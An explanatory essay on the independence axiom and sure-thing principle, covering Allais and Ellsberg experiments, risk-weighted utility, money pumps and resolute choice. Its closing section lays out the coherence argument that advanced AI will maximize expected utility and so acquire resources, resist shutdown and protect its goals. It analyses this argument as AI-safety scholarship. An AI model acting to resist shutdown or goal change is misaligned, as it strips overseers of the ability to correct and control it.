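# The independence axiom, the sure-thing principle and whether advanced AI must maximize expected utility

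## What do the independence axiom and the sure-thing principle say, and how do people's choices break them?

The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle are two rules in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, and ought to choose, when they do not know what will happen. Both rest on the idea that what two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Suppose someone must choose Rome or Lisbon for a holiday before a coin toss decides whether she goes. If the coin lands tails, she stays at work whichever city she chose. So if she would rather go to Rome, she should choose Rome, however dull the work is.

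Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, depends on these rules. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to the theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have recorded choices that don't fit the theory, whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes, and some philosophers think such choices can be rational.

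Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI will avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the AI cares about and better in none. They infer that such an AI can be represented as maximizing expected utility. How far that inference holds depends partly on what the independence axiom demands and on whether an agent that violates it is making a mistake.

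### Four axioms and a theorem

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a stated probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), asked what an agent's preferences among lotteries must be like for expected utility to describe them. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give the conditions in their modern form:

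- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z, for any lottery Z, so long as X and Y enter at the same probability and that probability is above zero.
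- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also the only difference between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

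Independence makes the formula a weighted sum. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. If a lottery yields x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, independence lets us replace each outcome with its matching best-or-worst lottery without changing how the agent ranks the whole, because the rest of the lottery stays the same in each swap. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain, and the chance of the best one is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. The agent wants that chance to be as high as possible, so it ranks lotteries by that sum.

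Preferences are then linear in probability. Shifting one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning a given prize is worth the same whether the chance of the prize rises from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%.

An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. The theorem starts from the agent's preferences, and the utility function is an observer's numerical summary of them. An agent that chose by habit, or from a long table of stored answers, would therefore count as an expected utility maximizer if its choices happened to fit the axioms.

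Defenders of independence usually argue that one possible outcome of a lottery cannot make another better or worse. Someone who prefers white wine to red may still want red with beef, because she has the wine and the beef together. But a lottery gives her only one of its outcomes, X on heads or Z on tails, so she never has both. Opponents answer that risk is a property of the whole lottery, and that changing one part can change how risky the whole is.

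### Savage's version

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, as they are in roulette, but most decisions don't come with given probabilities. Economists call it choice under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities and choice under uncertainty when she doesn't, and Stefánsson follows this distinction in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Leonard Savage built a theory of choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, he drew on Bruno de Finetti, Frank Ramsey, and von Neumann and Morgenstern.

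Savage's framework has states, outcomes and acts. A state is one complete way the world might be, and exactly one state is true. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, carrying an umbrella yields "dry but encumbered" if it rains and "encumbered for nothing" if it does not. The sure-thing principle is the second of Savage's seven postulates, P2. It applies to two acts whose outcomes match in every state outside some event E. If those outcomes are replaced with any others that also match in each of those states, and each act's outcomes inside E stay unchanged, P2 requires the agent's preference between the two acts to stay the same.

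Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. If an agent would rather bet on rain than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, Savage infers that it considers rain more probable. His postulates make such comparisons orderly and fine-grained enough to determine a single probability for every event and a utility function, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The sure-thing principle plays the same role for acts as independence does for lotteries.

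### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices designed to make people's intuitions conflict with expected utility theory. In the first, A gives 1 million for sure, while B gives an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, C gives an 11% chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, while D gives a 10% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C.

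No utilities for the three outcomes fit both preferences. Preferring A to B requires

u(1m) > 0.89 u(1m) + 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C requires

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m), which is the reverse. Being cautious about money does not help, since the contradiction holds whatever values u takes.

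Savage rewrote the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Choosing between A and B doesn't change the prize on tickets 12 to 100, and neither does choosing between C and D. The prize on those tickets is the only difference between the two problems, since A is identical to C, and B to D, on the first eleven. Under the sure-thing principle, anyone who picks A over B should therefore pick C over D.

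### What the experiments found

The best-known test is in *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), which put hypothetical questions to students and university staff. In its version of Allais's problem, 72 people chose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these, 82% chose the sure amount. A second problem removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, and 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. The paper reports that 61% made both popular choices. These figures can't all be right, because majorities of 82% and 83% must overlap in at least 65% of the sample.

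Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people a simpler pair of questions. 80% preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question divides both probabilities in the first by four, which is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing, so switching violates independence. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, and their prospect theory replaces probabilities with decision weights that allow for this.

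These results have replicated well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. They reproduced 94% of the individual results and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions. The comparisons that failed in some countries all concerned the difference between gains and losses, and those relevant to independence held in all 19 countries. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, and the money was again hypothetical.

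Repeating the same questions cannot show how much the results depend on those questions. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. Their data include John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller's 2012 study of a representative Dutch sample, and 2016 experiments by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues. The table gives some of the contrasts, from the manuscript version of the paper. "Allais pattern" means choosing A and D; "reverse pattern" means choosing B and C, which also breaks independence.

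| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 US dollars) | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | 236 | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, options shown in three steps | 212 | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, high stakes | 401 | 5.7 million, hypothetical | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, low stakes | 501 | 28, hypothetical | 15.4% | 5.8% |
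| Huck and Müller, low stakes | 524 | 28, real | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, fourth problem | 155 | 23, real | 3.2% | 56.2% |

In the Dutch sample, the size of the prize mattered a good deal, but real payment made almost no difference. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing the options as plain lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raises the chance of the Allais pattern by about 13 percentage points. Hypothetical payment adds about 10 points, but that estimate is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among experiments from the same article. The pattern is also more likely when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. Allais split the shifted probability ten to one between the top prize and nothing. Experiments that split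 it evenly tend to find the reverse pattern, as Baillon's did. Changes in an experiment's design can therefore easily reverse the direction of the violations. They are less likely to eliminate the violations, though most people comply when the prizes are small and the layout is plain.

Some of the remainder may be noise, since people often answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose someone's true preferences fit expected utility, but a random error of constant size disturbs each judgement. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but not the error. A person who prefers the sure 3,000 might then pick it 80% of the time in the first pair and pick its counterpart only slightly more than half the time in the second. Pooled over many people, these choices would look like a common ratio effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and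 colleagues raised this problem in 2024, asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also misleading under many models of noise. They propose counting an effect only where the majority preference switches between the two choices, because this kind of noise can move choices closer to an even split but cannot reverse the majority. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the gap to earlier researchers mostly using prizes and probabilities for which the effect is strong, so the violation is real but holds in a narrower range of cases than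 its fame suggests.

### The Ellsberg urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example involves unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 100 if the ball is one of that bet's winning colours.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
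|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. Ellsberg reported these choices after informally questioning colleagues, without a controlled experiment. They are now a standard finding called ambiguity aversion, and researchers test language models for it too. Let b be the probability that the chooser assigns to black. Preferring red to black requires b to be below 1/3. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, and the bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1 − b, so preferring black or yellow requires b to be above 1/3, and no value of b meets both requirements. The choices also break the sure-thing principle directly, because the two bets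 in each pair pay the same on yellow, and only that shared payment changes from one pair to the other.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, does fit the common choices. The agent keeps a set of admissible probabilities instead of a single one, works out a bet's expected utility under each, and judges the bet by the lowest result. Here the chance of black may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The last column of the table gives the worst case for each bet. The agent chooses the bet with a worst case of 1/3 over the one with 0, and the bet with 2/3 over the one with 1/3, which matches both common choices.

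Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker form of independence, in which mixing two options with a third must preserve the preference between them only when the third pays the same in every state. The urn shows why they weaken the axiom. A prize on yellow complements a prize on black, because together they cover exactly 60 balls and the unknown proportion no longer matters. The usual defence of independence rules out this kind of interaction. Maxmin doesn't explain the Allais choices, because when the probabilities are known, the set of possible probability distributions has one member and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

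### Mistakes, or different outcomes?

Savage thought the Allais choices were errors. He had been drawn to A and D himself, but after writing out the tickets he kept A and switched from D to C, and he regarded the switch as a correction. On this view, the paradox is a fact about people and doesn't count against the rule. Conlisk's figures give this view some support, since the Allais pattern fell from 43.6% to 10.8% when he presented the options in steps. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed participants the arguments for and against the principle, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), violations persisted. Changing the layout is also an imperfect test of whether the choices are errors, because presenting the options in steps draws attention to the part where they differ and away from the overall chance of ending with nothing, which may be what the chooser cares about. Lara Buchak's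 risk-weighted expected utility is one theory on which such a concern is rational.

The Allais choices may violate completeness rather than independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed an agent's probabilities and utilities to be indeterminate, so that some options are not comparable and completeness fails. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that the Allais choices then do not violate independence.

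Another response keeps all the axioms and changes the description of the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a sure million, while someone who chooses D and draws it gets nothing when that was likely anyway. If these are different outcomes, they may have different utilities. B and D then no longer match on the first eleven tickets, and the contradiction disappears. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, extends this idea beyond frustration and regret. Someone near the end of her life might make the Allais choices over money that her children will receive after her death, when she can't regret anything. She dislikes taking avoidable risks, so Schwarz argues that the description of the outcome should include her having taken one.

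The obvious objection is that this can excuse any sequence of choices, because one can always invent an agent that wants to make exactly those choices, and the axiom then forbids nothing. Schwarz grants that expected utility theory alone rules out no behaviour, but replies that many scientific theories can be tested only together with background assumptions. There is often good evidence about what people want, such as that players in a world chess championship want to win. But he also identifies a problem that this reply does not solve. Suppose a mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than hand it to either child, because the toss is fair. The outcome "Abbie gets the treat, with no chance involved" cannot be a prize in a lottery, because a lottery involves chance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern construction needs preferences over all such lotteries, but some of them are impossible here.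 So when an agent's concerns are rich enough to avoid the paradox, the theorem that was supposed to give it a utility function no longer applies.

One remedy is to limit how finely outcomes may be divided. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This restores content to the axiom, but it requires a prior judgement about what an agent may rationally care about. The two sides in the debate over the Allais choices would then argue about whether a forgone million is a legitimate concern, which is close to their original disagreement.

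Koch and colleagues give redescription a precise form. Their outcomes record what the agent chose, what it received, and what each alternative would have yielded. To the money received they add a term for regret or rejoicing, 1 − exp(−λd), where d is the amount received minus the amount the other option would have paid and λ sets the strength of the feeling. With independent draws and λ = 0.003, the sure 3,000 in the first of Kahneman and Tversky's simpler pair of questions scores about 2,985, and the 80% chance of 4,000 scores about 1,580. In the scaled-down question, the 20% chance of 4,000 scores about −820 and the 25% chance of 3,000 about −23,660. The formula therefore matches the common choice in both questions. These choices satisfy independence on the larger set of outcomes because "nothing, having turned down the other lottery" is no longer an element that the two options share.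 But the match requires very strong regret. Receiving nothing when the other lottery paid 4,000 lowers the score by about 163,000, on a scale where each dollar adds one, and at λ = 0.002 the formula already picks the gamble in the first question, contrary to the common choice.

Because the set of outcomes is fixed in advance, independence still rules out some preferences, which weakens the triviality objection. Adding a separate axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes, restores ordinary utility, and a regretful chooser rejects this axiom. A drawback of the construction is that the agent must rank even policies that depend on what every alternative would have yielded, which nobody could carry out. Koch and colleagues also show that preferences that shift with the options on offer can violate transitivity if one looks only at the money people receive.

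## Can a rational agent reject independence without being exploited?

One way to defend the independence axiom is to redescribe the outcomes so that people who make the Allais choices don't break it. The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts that they break it but denies that this is a mistake. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational agent may care about features of an option as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. The usual reply is that such an agent will sometimes pay for things it could have had for free. Whether this happens depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices.

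### Risk-weighted expected utility

To score an option by Buchak's rule, order its outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ. Start from the worst utility, since the agent is certain to get at least that. Then add each further gain in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

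where P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The risk function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility in an unfamiliar arrangement. If r(p) = p², gains that are less than certain count for less than their probability, and the agent is cautious.

Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Allais's option B gives a 99% chance of at least 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

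| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of 1 million, 10% of 5 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 5 million | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Buchak's agent picks A and D, as many people do, while an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities picks B and D. They differ because Buchak's agent gives the 1% chance of losing the million more weight in the first problem than in the second. In the first, choosing B over A lowers the chance of winning at least a million from 100% to 99%, and r falls by 0.0199. In the second, choosing D over C lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, and r falls by only 0.0021. The chance of the bigger prize has a weight of 0.01 in both problems, which is too little to make up for the loss in the first but more than enough in the second.

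In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Buchak suggests that a person is free to choose his own r because his utilities and probabilities may not settle his preferences. He must still decide how heavily to count the worse possible results compared with the better ones. She compares this to a problem of fair distribution among the people he might become, where he may give priority to the worst off. The theory also separates two kinds of caution that expected utility theory does not distinguish. A second million may be worth less to someone than the first, or he may dislike a wide spread of possible results. As Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but denies that it is necessary.

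The function p² is a strong form of caution. If utility were proportional to money, an agent with this function would turn down a coin toss that could win it 299 or lose it 100. A milder function would avoid that result, but Buchak's rule has a deeper problem. It can't replace an uncertain future with its average utility without changing the answer, as expected utility theory can, because averaging removes the spread that the rule takes into account. This matters because even a sure million leaves the rest of life uncertain. Suppose a fair coin, unconnected with the lottery, will make the agent's life better or worse by 0.2, a fifth of what the first million is worth. A then scores 0.90 and B about 0.91. The agent still prefers D to C, so it now makes the same choices as the expected utility maximizer. With p², the agent shows the Allais pattern only if the coin changes things by less than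 about 0.1. People may ignore such background risks when they think about a lottery, but then what the rule recommends depends on what they ignore, and its defenders need to explain what a rational agent may leave out.

### One choice after another

The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns choices made over time. In a version of the first Allais problem split into stages, the agent has an 89% chance of receiving 1 million with nothing to decide. Otherwise, it chooses between 1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of 5 million.

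If the agent plans to take the sure million, it gets 1 million whatever happens, as in option A. If it plans to gamble, its overall chances are those of option B. At the start it prefers the safe plan, which scores 1 against 0.9901 for the plan to gamble. But if it reaches the later choice, it no longer has the 89% chance of a million. The gamble now scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, against 1 for the sure million, so the agent prefers to gamble.

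Suppose someone offers at the start to remove the gamble for a small fee. Three agents with the same initial preferences respond differently.

| Agent | At the start | At the later choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: picks the best plan without asking whether it will keep to it | Refuses the fee, plans to play safe | Gambles | B |
| Sophisticated: predicts its later choice and plans around it | Pays the fee | Has no gamble to choose | A, less the fee |
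| Resolute: picks the best plan and carries it out | Refuses the fee, plans to play safe | Takes the sure million | A |

The sophisticated agent knows it would gamble later, so refusing the fee amounts to choosing B. It will pay any fee that lowers its utility by less than 0.0099. It then has a million minus the fee in every case, although it could have refused to pay and taken the full million in every case.

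The naive agent avoids this trap but falls into another. Suppose it starts with B. It pays a small fee to exchange B for A, and if the later choice comes up, it pays again to exchange the sure million for the gamble. It has then paid two fees for the gamble that B would have given it anyway. If the later choice never comes up, it has paid one fee for the million that B would also have given it. A sophisticated agent refuses the first exchange because it foresees that it would go on to make the second.

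These preferences can also lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first whether the draw has fallen in the 89% part, where both pay a million. If it learns that the draw has fallen elsewhere, it will gamble, so accepting the offer amounts to choosing B. A sophisticated agent foresees this and, because it prefers A, would decline the offer. An expected utility maximizer never expects to lose by getting free information before it chooses.

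### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) that an agent must obey independence to avoid all such conflicts between plans and later choices. In outline, the theorem assumes that the agent carries out the plan it most prefers at the start. It also assumes that the agent considers only what is still possible, so it treats a later choice just as it would if the decision began there.

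Hammond's premises imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and faces a decision tree that leads to a choice between X and Y with probability p and otherwise gives Z. If the agent reaches that choice, Z is no longer possible, so it picks X, whatever Z was. Since the agent carries out the plan it preferred at the start, it must have preferred the mixture of X and Z to the mixture of Y and Z, as the independence axiom requires. With a continuity condition added, the premises also imply that the agent maximizes expected utility.

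The naive agent gives up following through. The resolute agent gives up choosing only by what is still possible, because it turns down a gamble that it would take if the decision began there. The sophisticated agent carries out every plan it adopts, but it also gives up following through in the sense that it doesn't always adopt the plan it most prefers among those the decision tree allows. It therefore violates Hammond's requirement that the outcomes an agent chooses not depend on the structure of the tree. It takes A when offered A and B in a single choice, but ends up with B when offered the same options in stages with no way to remove the gamble.

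According to Levi, Hammond thought that much of the controversy over independence could be resolved by working out what follows from valuing acts by their consequences, which hardly anyone questions. But a resolute agent also values a plan by its consequences, counting all those that were possible when it adopted the plan, even the ones that can no longer occur. Hammond's second premise therefore needs its own defence.

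### Gustafsson's money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses trees like this one to argue that violating independence is irrational. His general version starts with an agent that prefers X to Y, but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same probabilities. The agent holds the mixture of Y and Z, and an exploiter offers to leave it alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the draw gives it Y, the exploiter will offer to swap Y for X, and the agent knows it would accept. Refusing therefore amounts to holding the mixture of X and Z, which the agent likes less than the mixture of Y and Z minus the fee. So the agent pays the fee to keep the mixture it already had. In the Allais tree, X is the gamble, and Y and Z are both 1 million.

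The Allais choices alone don't imply that the agent prefers the gamble at the later stage. Someone who makes them might prefer the sure million there and so escape that money pump. Gustafsson has another that needs only the Allais choices. The agent holds a ticket that pays out option C if a fair coin lands heads and option B if it lands tails. An exploiter offers to leave the ticket alone for one fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will later offer it D in place of C, or A in place of B, for two fees, and the agent will accept. But an even chance of A or D is the same lottery as an even chance of B or C, because both give a 50% chance of 1 million, a 5% chance of 5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Refusing would leave the agent with the chances it already had at twice the fee, so it pays the single fee. The argument's only principle about risk is that the same chances are better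 with a smaller fee, and Buchak accepts a stronger principle. A parallel scheme works against the Ellsberg choices.

Gustafsson sets out what his general money pump assumes:

- The agent reasons backwards from its later choices, and at each stage it considers only what lies ahead.
- Whenever it prefers one option to another, it would still prefer that option with some small fee attached.
- A rational agent that knows what choices it will face doesn't pay for something it could keep for free.
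- The tree is possible, and it counts against an agent's preferences if they would make it pay there, even if it never meets such a tree.

The argument so far rules out only an outright reversal of preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom also forbids preferring X to Y while being indifferent between the two mixtures. To rule that out, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a further dominance principle. His case for the full axiom therefore depends on his separate money pump for completeness, which is more controversial.

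The loss in the Allais tree is small, and an exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences and control its choices. Gustafsson treats the willingness to pay as a sign that something is wrong with the preferences, without predicting that such exploiters will appear. Schwarz takes a similar view in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, where the real fault is choosing a dominated strategy and the lost money is incidental. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, however, Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. He does so by comparing a money pump for cyclic preferences with a betting scheme against people who expect their own beliefs to shift, both of which work only if the exploiter is persistent.

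### May an agent stick to its plan?

A resolute agent rejects the assumption that it should consider only what lies ahead. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On his account, an agent assesses the whole tree, chooses the best plan and carries it out without reassessing at each stage. In the Allais tree, it receives the full million in every case, whereas a sophisticated agent with the same initial preferences receives a million minus a fee. Resolute choice therefore does better by the standard that money-pump arguments use.

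Gustafsson thinks the position loses its appeal once its defenders explain what happens at the later choice. One possible explanation is that the agent acts against its preference for the gamble. He considers that irrational, because the preference already takes account of everything the agent cares about. A defender might answer that playing safe is still better than what the agent could have expected without the plan. Gustafsson replies that, by then, the agent can still choose the gamble but can no longer choose to have gone without the plan.

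Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants to gamble. Gustafsson, who attributes this version to McClennen, objects that an agent that has to replace its preferences to avoid exploitation has conceded that something was wrong with them. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to gamble, like Odysseus tied to the mast, the agent has used an option that wasn't in the original decision tree, and an exploiter could make that option expensive.

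Finally, the agent may care about keeping to its plans, so that a million obtained by keeping to a plan is a different outcome from a million obtained otherwise. McClennen took this position in later work. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to keep to it when the reasons for making it no longer apply, and he compares caring about keeping to such a plan to caring about sunk costs.

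The agent planned to play safe because of the risk in the lottery as a whole, so its reasons may no longer apply now that part of the lottery is over. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that risks already run can still matter. His example is the mother who tosses a coin to decide who gets the treat. Once the coin has favoured Abbie, she prefers Abbie to have it, because Ben has had his chance. Gustafsson answers that receiving a treat fairly is a different outcome from receiving it unfairly, but this is redescription again and has the same problems.

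Whatever we conclude about the mother, a resolute agent can't be faulted for being exploitable. By playing safe it gives up a gamble that would probably have paid 5 million but might have paid nothing, so its strategy is not dominated. A critic can still claim that it is irrational to act on a preference about the whole tree once part of the tree can no longer be reached. But this claim is a premise of the money-pump argument, so the argument can't establish it.

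### Possibilities that did not happen

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defends the resolute agent. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from the other postulates before finding that they could do geometry without it. Similarly, the post argues that accepting both of Hammond's premises is sufficient to protect an agent from exploitation, but not necessary.

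He first wrote that sophisticated agents are also immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that a sophisticated agent that violates independence sometimes has to choose a dominated plan, as when it pays the fee in the Allais tree. On the usual definition, that is a money pump. The author accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

Thornley also put Gustafsson's dilemma to him: a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or changes them. He replied that the agent's preferences concern the whole course of events, so at the later choice they haven't changed and the agent isn't acting against them. This position is consistent, and it means that the agent's ranking of a sure million against the gamble depends on an 89% chance it no longer has.

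A 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, quoted in the post, gives a more general reason for accepting that dependence. Garrabrant claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Updateless decision theory drops this assumption. An updateless agent chooses a policy for every observation it might make, and keeps judging its actions by how that policy does across all of them. At the later choice, an updateless agent with Buchak's preferences still counts the sure million as part of a policy worth 1 and the gamble as part of a policy worth 0.9901. So it takes the sure million without appealing to having made a plan, an appeal Gustafsson finds empty.

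However, as one commenter pointed out, an updateless agent can obey independence when it chooses among policies. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an updateless expected utility maximizer chooses the policy of gambling, which has an expected utility of 1.09, over the alternative, which has 1. Another commenter recalled that the original 2009 account of the theory used expected utility as a placeholder method for handling uncertainty about mathematics. Updatelessness therefore undercuts Hammond's argument for independence but is not an argument against the axiom.

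### Does maximizing growth violate independence?

The post also gives an example of an agent that violates independence and prospers. It comes from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, in which an agent maximizes the growth rate of its wealth over time. Suppose a fair coin flip each round either raises the agent's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so almost everyone who keeps staking everything ends up with almost nothing. An agent that maximizes its long-run growth rate therefore won't stake everything.

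The approach recommends maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply wealth, as they do here, and maximizing expected wealth when they add to it. The author concludes that the agent's utility function depends on its surroundings, and that independence rules this out.

Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that when gains multiply, an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth would make exactly the same choices, and that agent satisfies independence by construction. It bets differently in different surroundings because the same bet leads to different final wealth, but its ranking of final wealth stays fixed. The author replied that the two agents choose differently when gains add, which is true for large bets. With wealth of 100, a coin toss that wins 60 or loses 50 has an expected gain of 5, so an agent maximizing expected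 wealth accepts, while the logarithmic agent refuses. The difference almost disappears when bets are small relative to wealth. The commenter answered that when bets are large, the logarithmic agent is the one that protects its long-run growth.

An agent can depart from logarithmic utility without violating independence. The author argues that a shared component Z can determine whether a whole package counts as multiplying wealth or adding to it, and so can reverse the ranking of X and Y. Such a reversal would violate independence, but he doesn't demonstrate it with a specific pair of lotteries. Another commenter thought the theory violates completeness instead, because no single transformation of wealth suits both a lottery that multiplies wealth and one that adds to it, so the two have no common scale. The commenters are right that the agent maximizes expected logarithmic utility for repeated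 bets that multiply wealth, where the case for maximizing growth is strongest. There the agent never has to resist a later preference to keep to its plan, so the example doesn't support resolute choice either.

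## Do coherence arguments show that advanced AI will maximize expected utility?

Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, but some AI safety researchers use them to predict what advanced AI will do. In an early example, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from an agent's need to avoid "vulnerabilities", or ways of losing resources without any benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea in 2015 and again in 2019. His 2019 piece, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that a family of theorems all support the conclusion that if an agent isn't visibly defeating its own purposes, we can describe it as maximizing expected utility.

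The full argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situations.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility.
4. Such an AI will pursue goals, and almost any goal gives it reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown and protect its goals from change.
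5. So advanced AI will be dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out the usual argument for step 2, which is that developers will work hard to make these systems competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent.

Three claims are easy to confuse. The first, which Gustafsson defends, is that rationality requires the axioms. The second, made in steps 1 to 3, is that advanced AI will satisfy them. This could be false even if Gustafsson is right, because an AI might be irrational in ways that do it little harm. The third, made in steps 4 and 5, is that such an AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. That depends on the AI's goals, which the axioms don't specify.

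### A utility function for any behaviour

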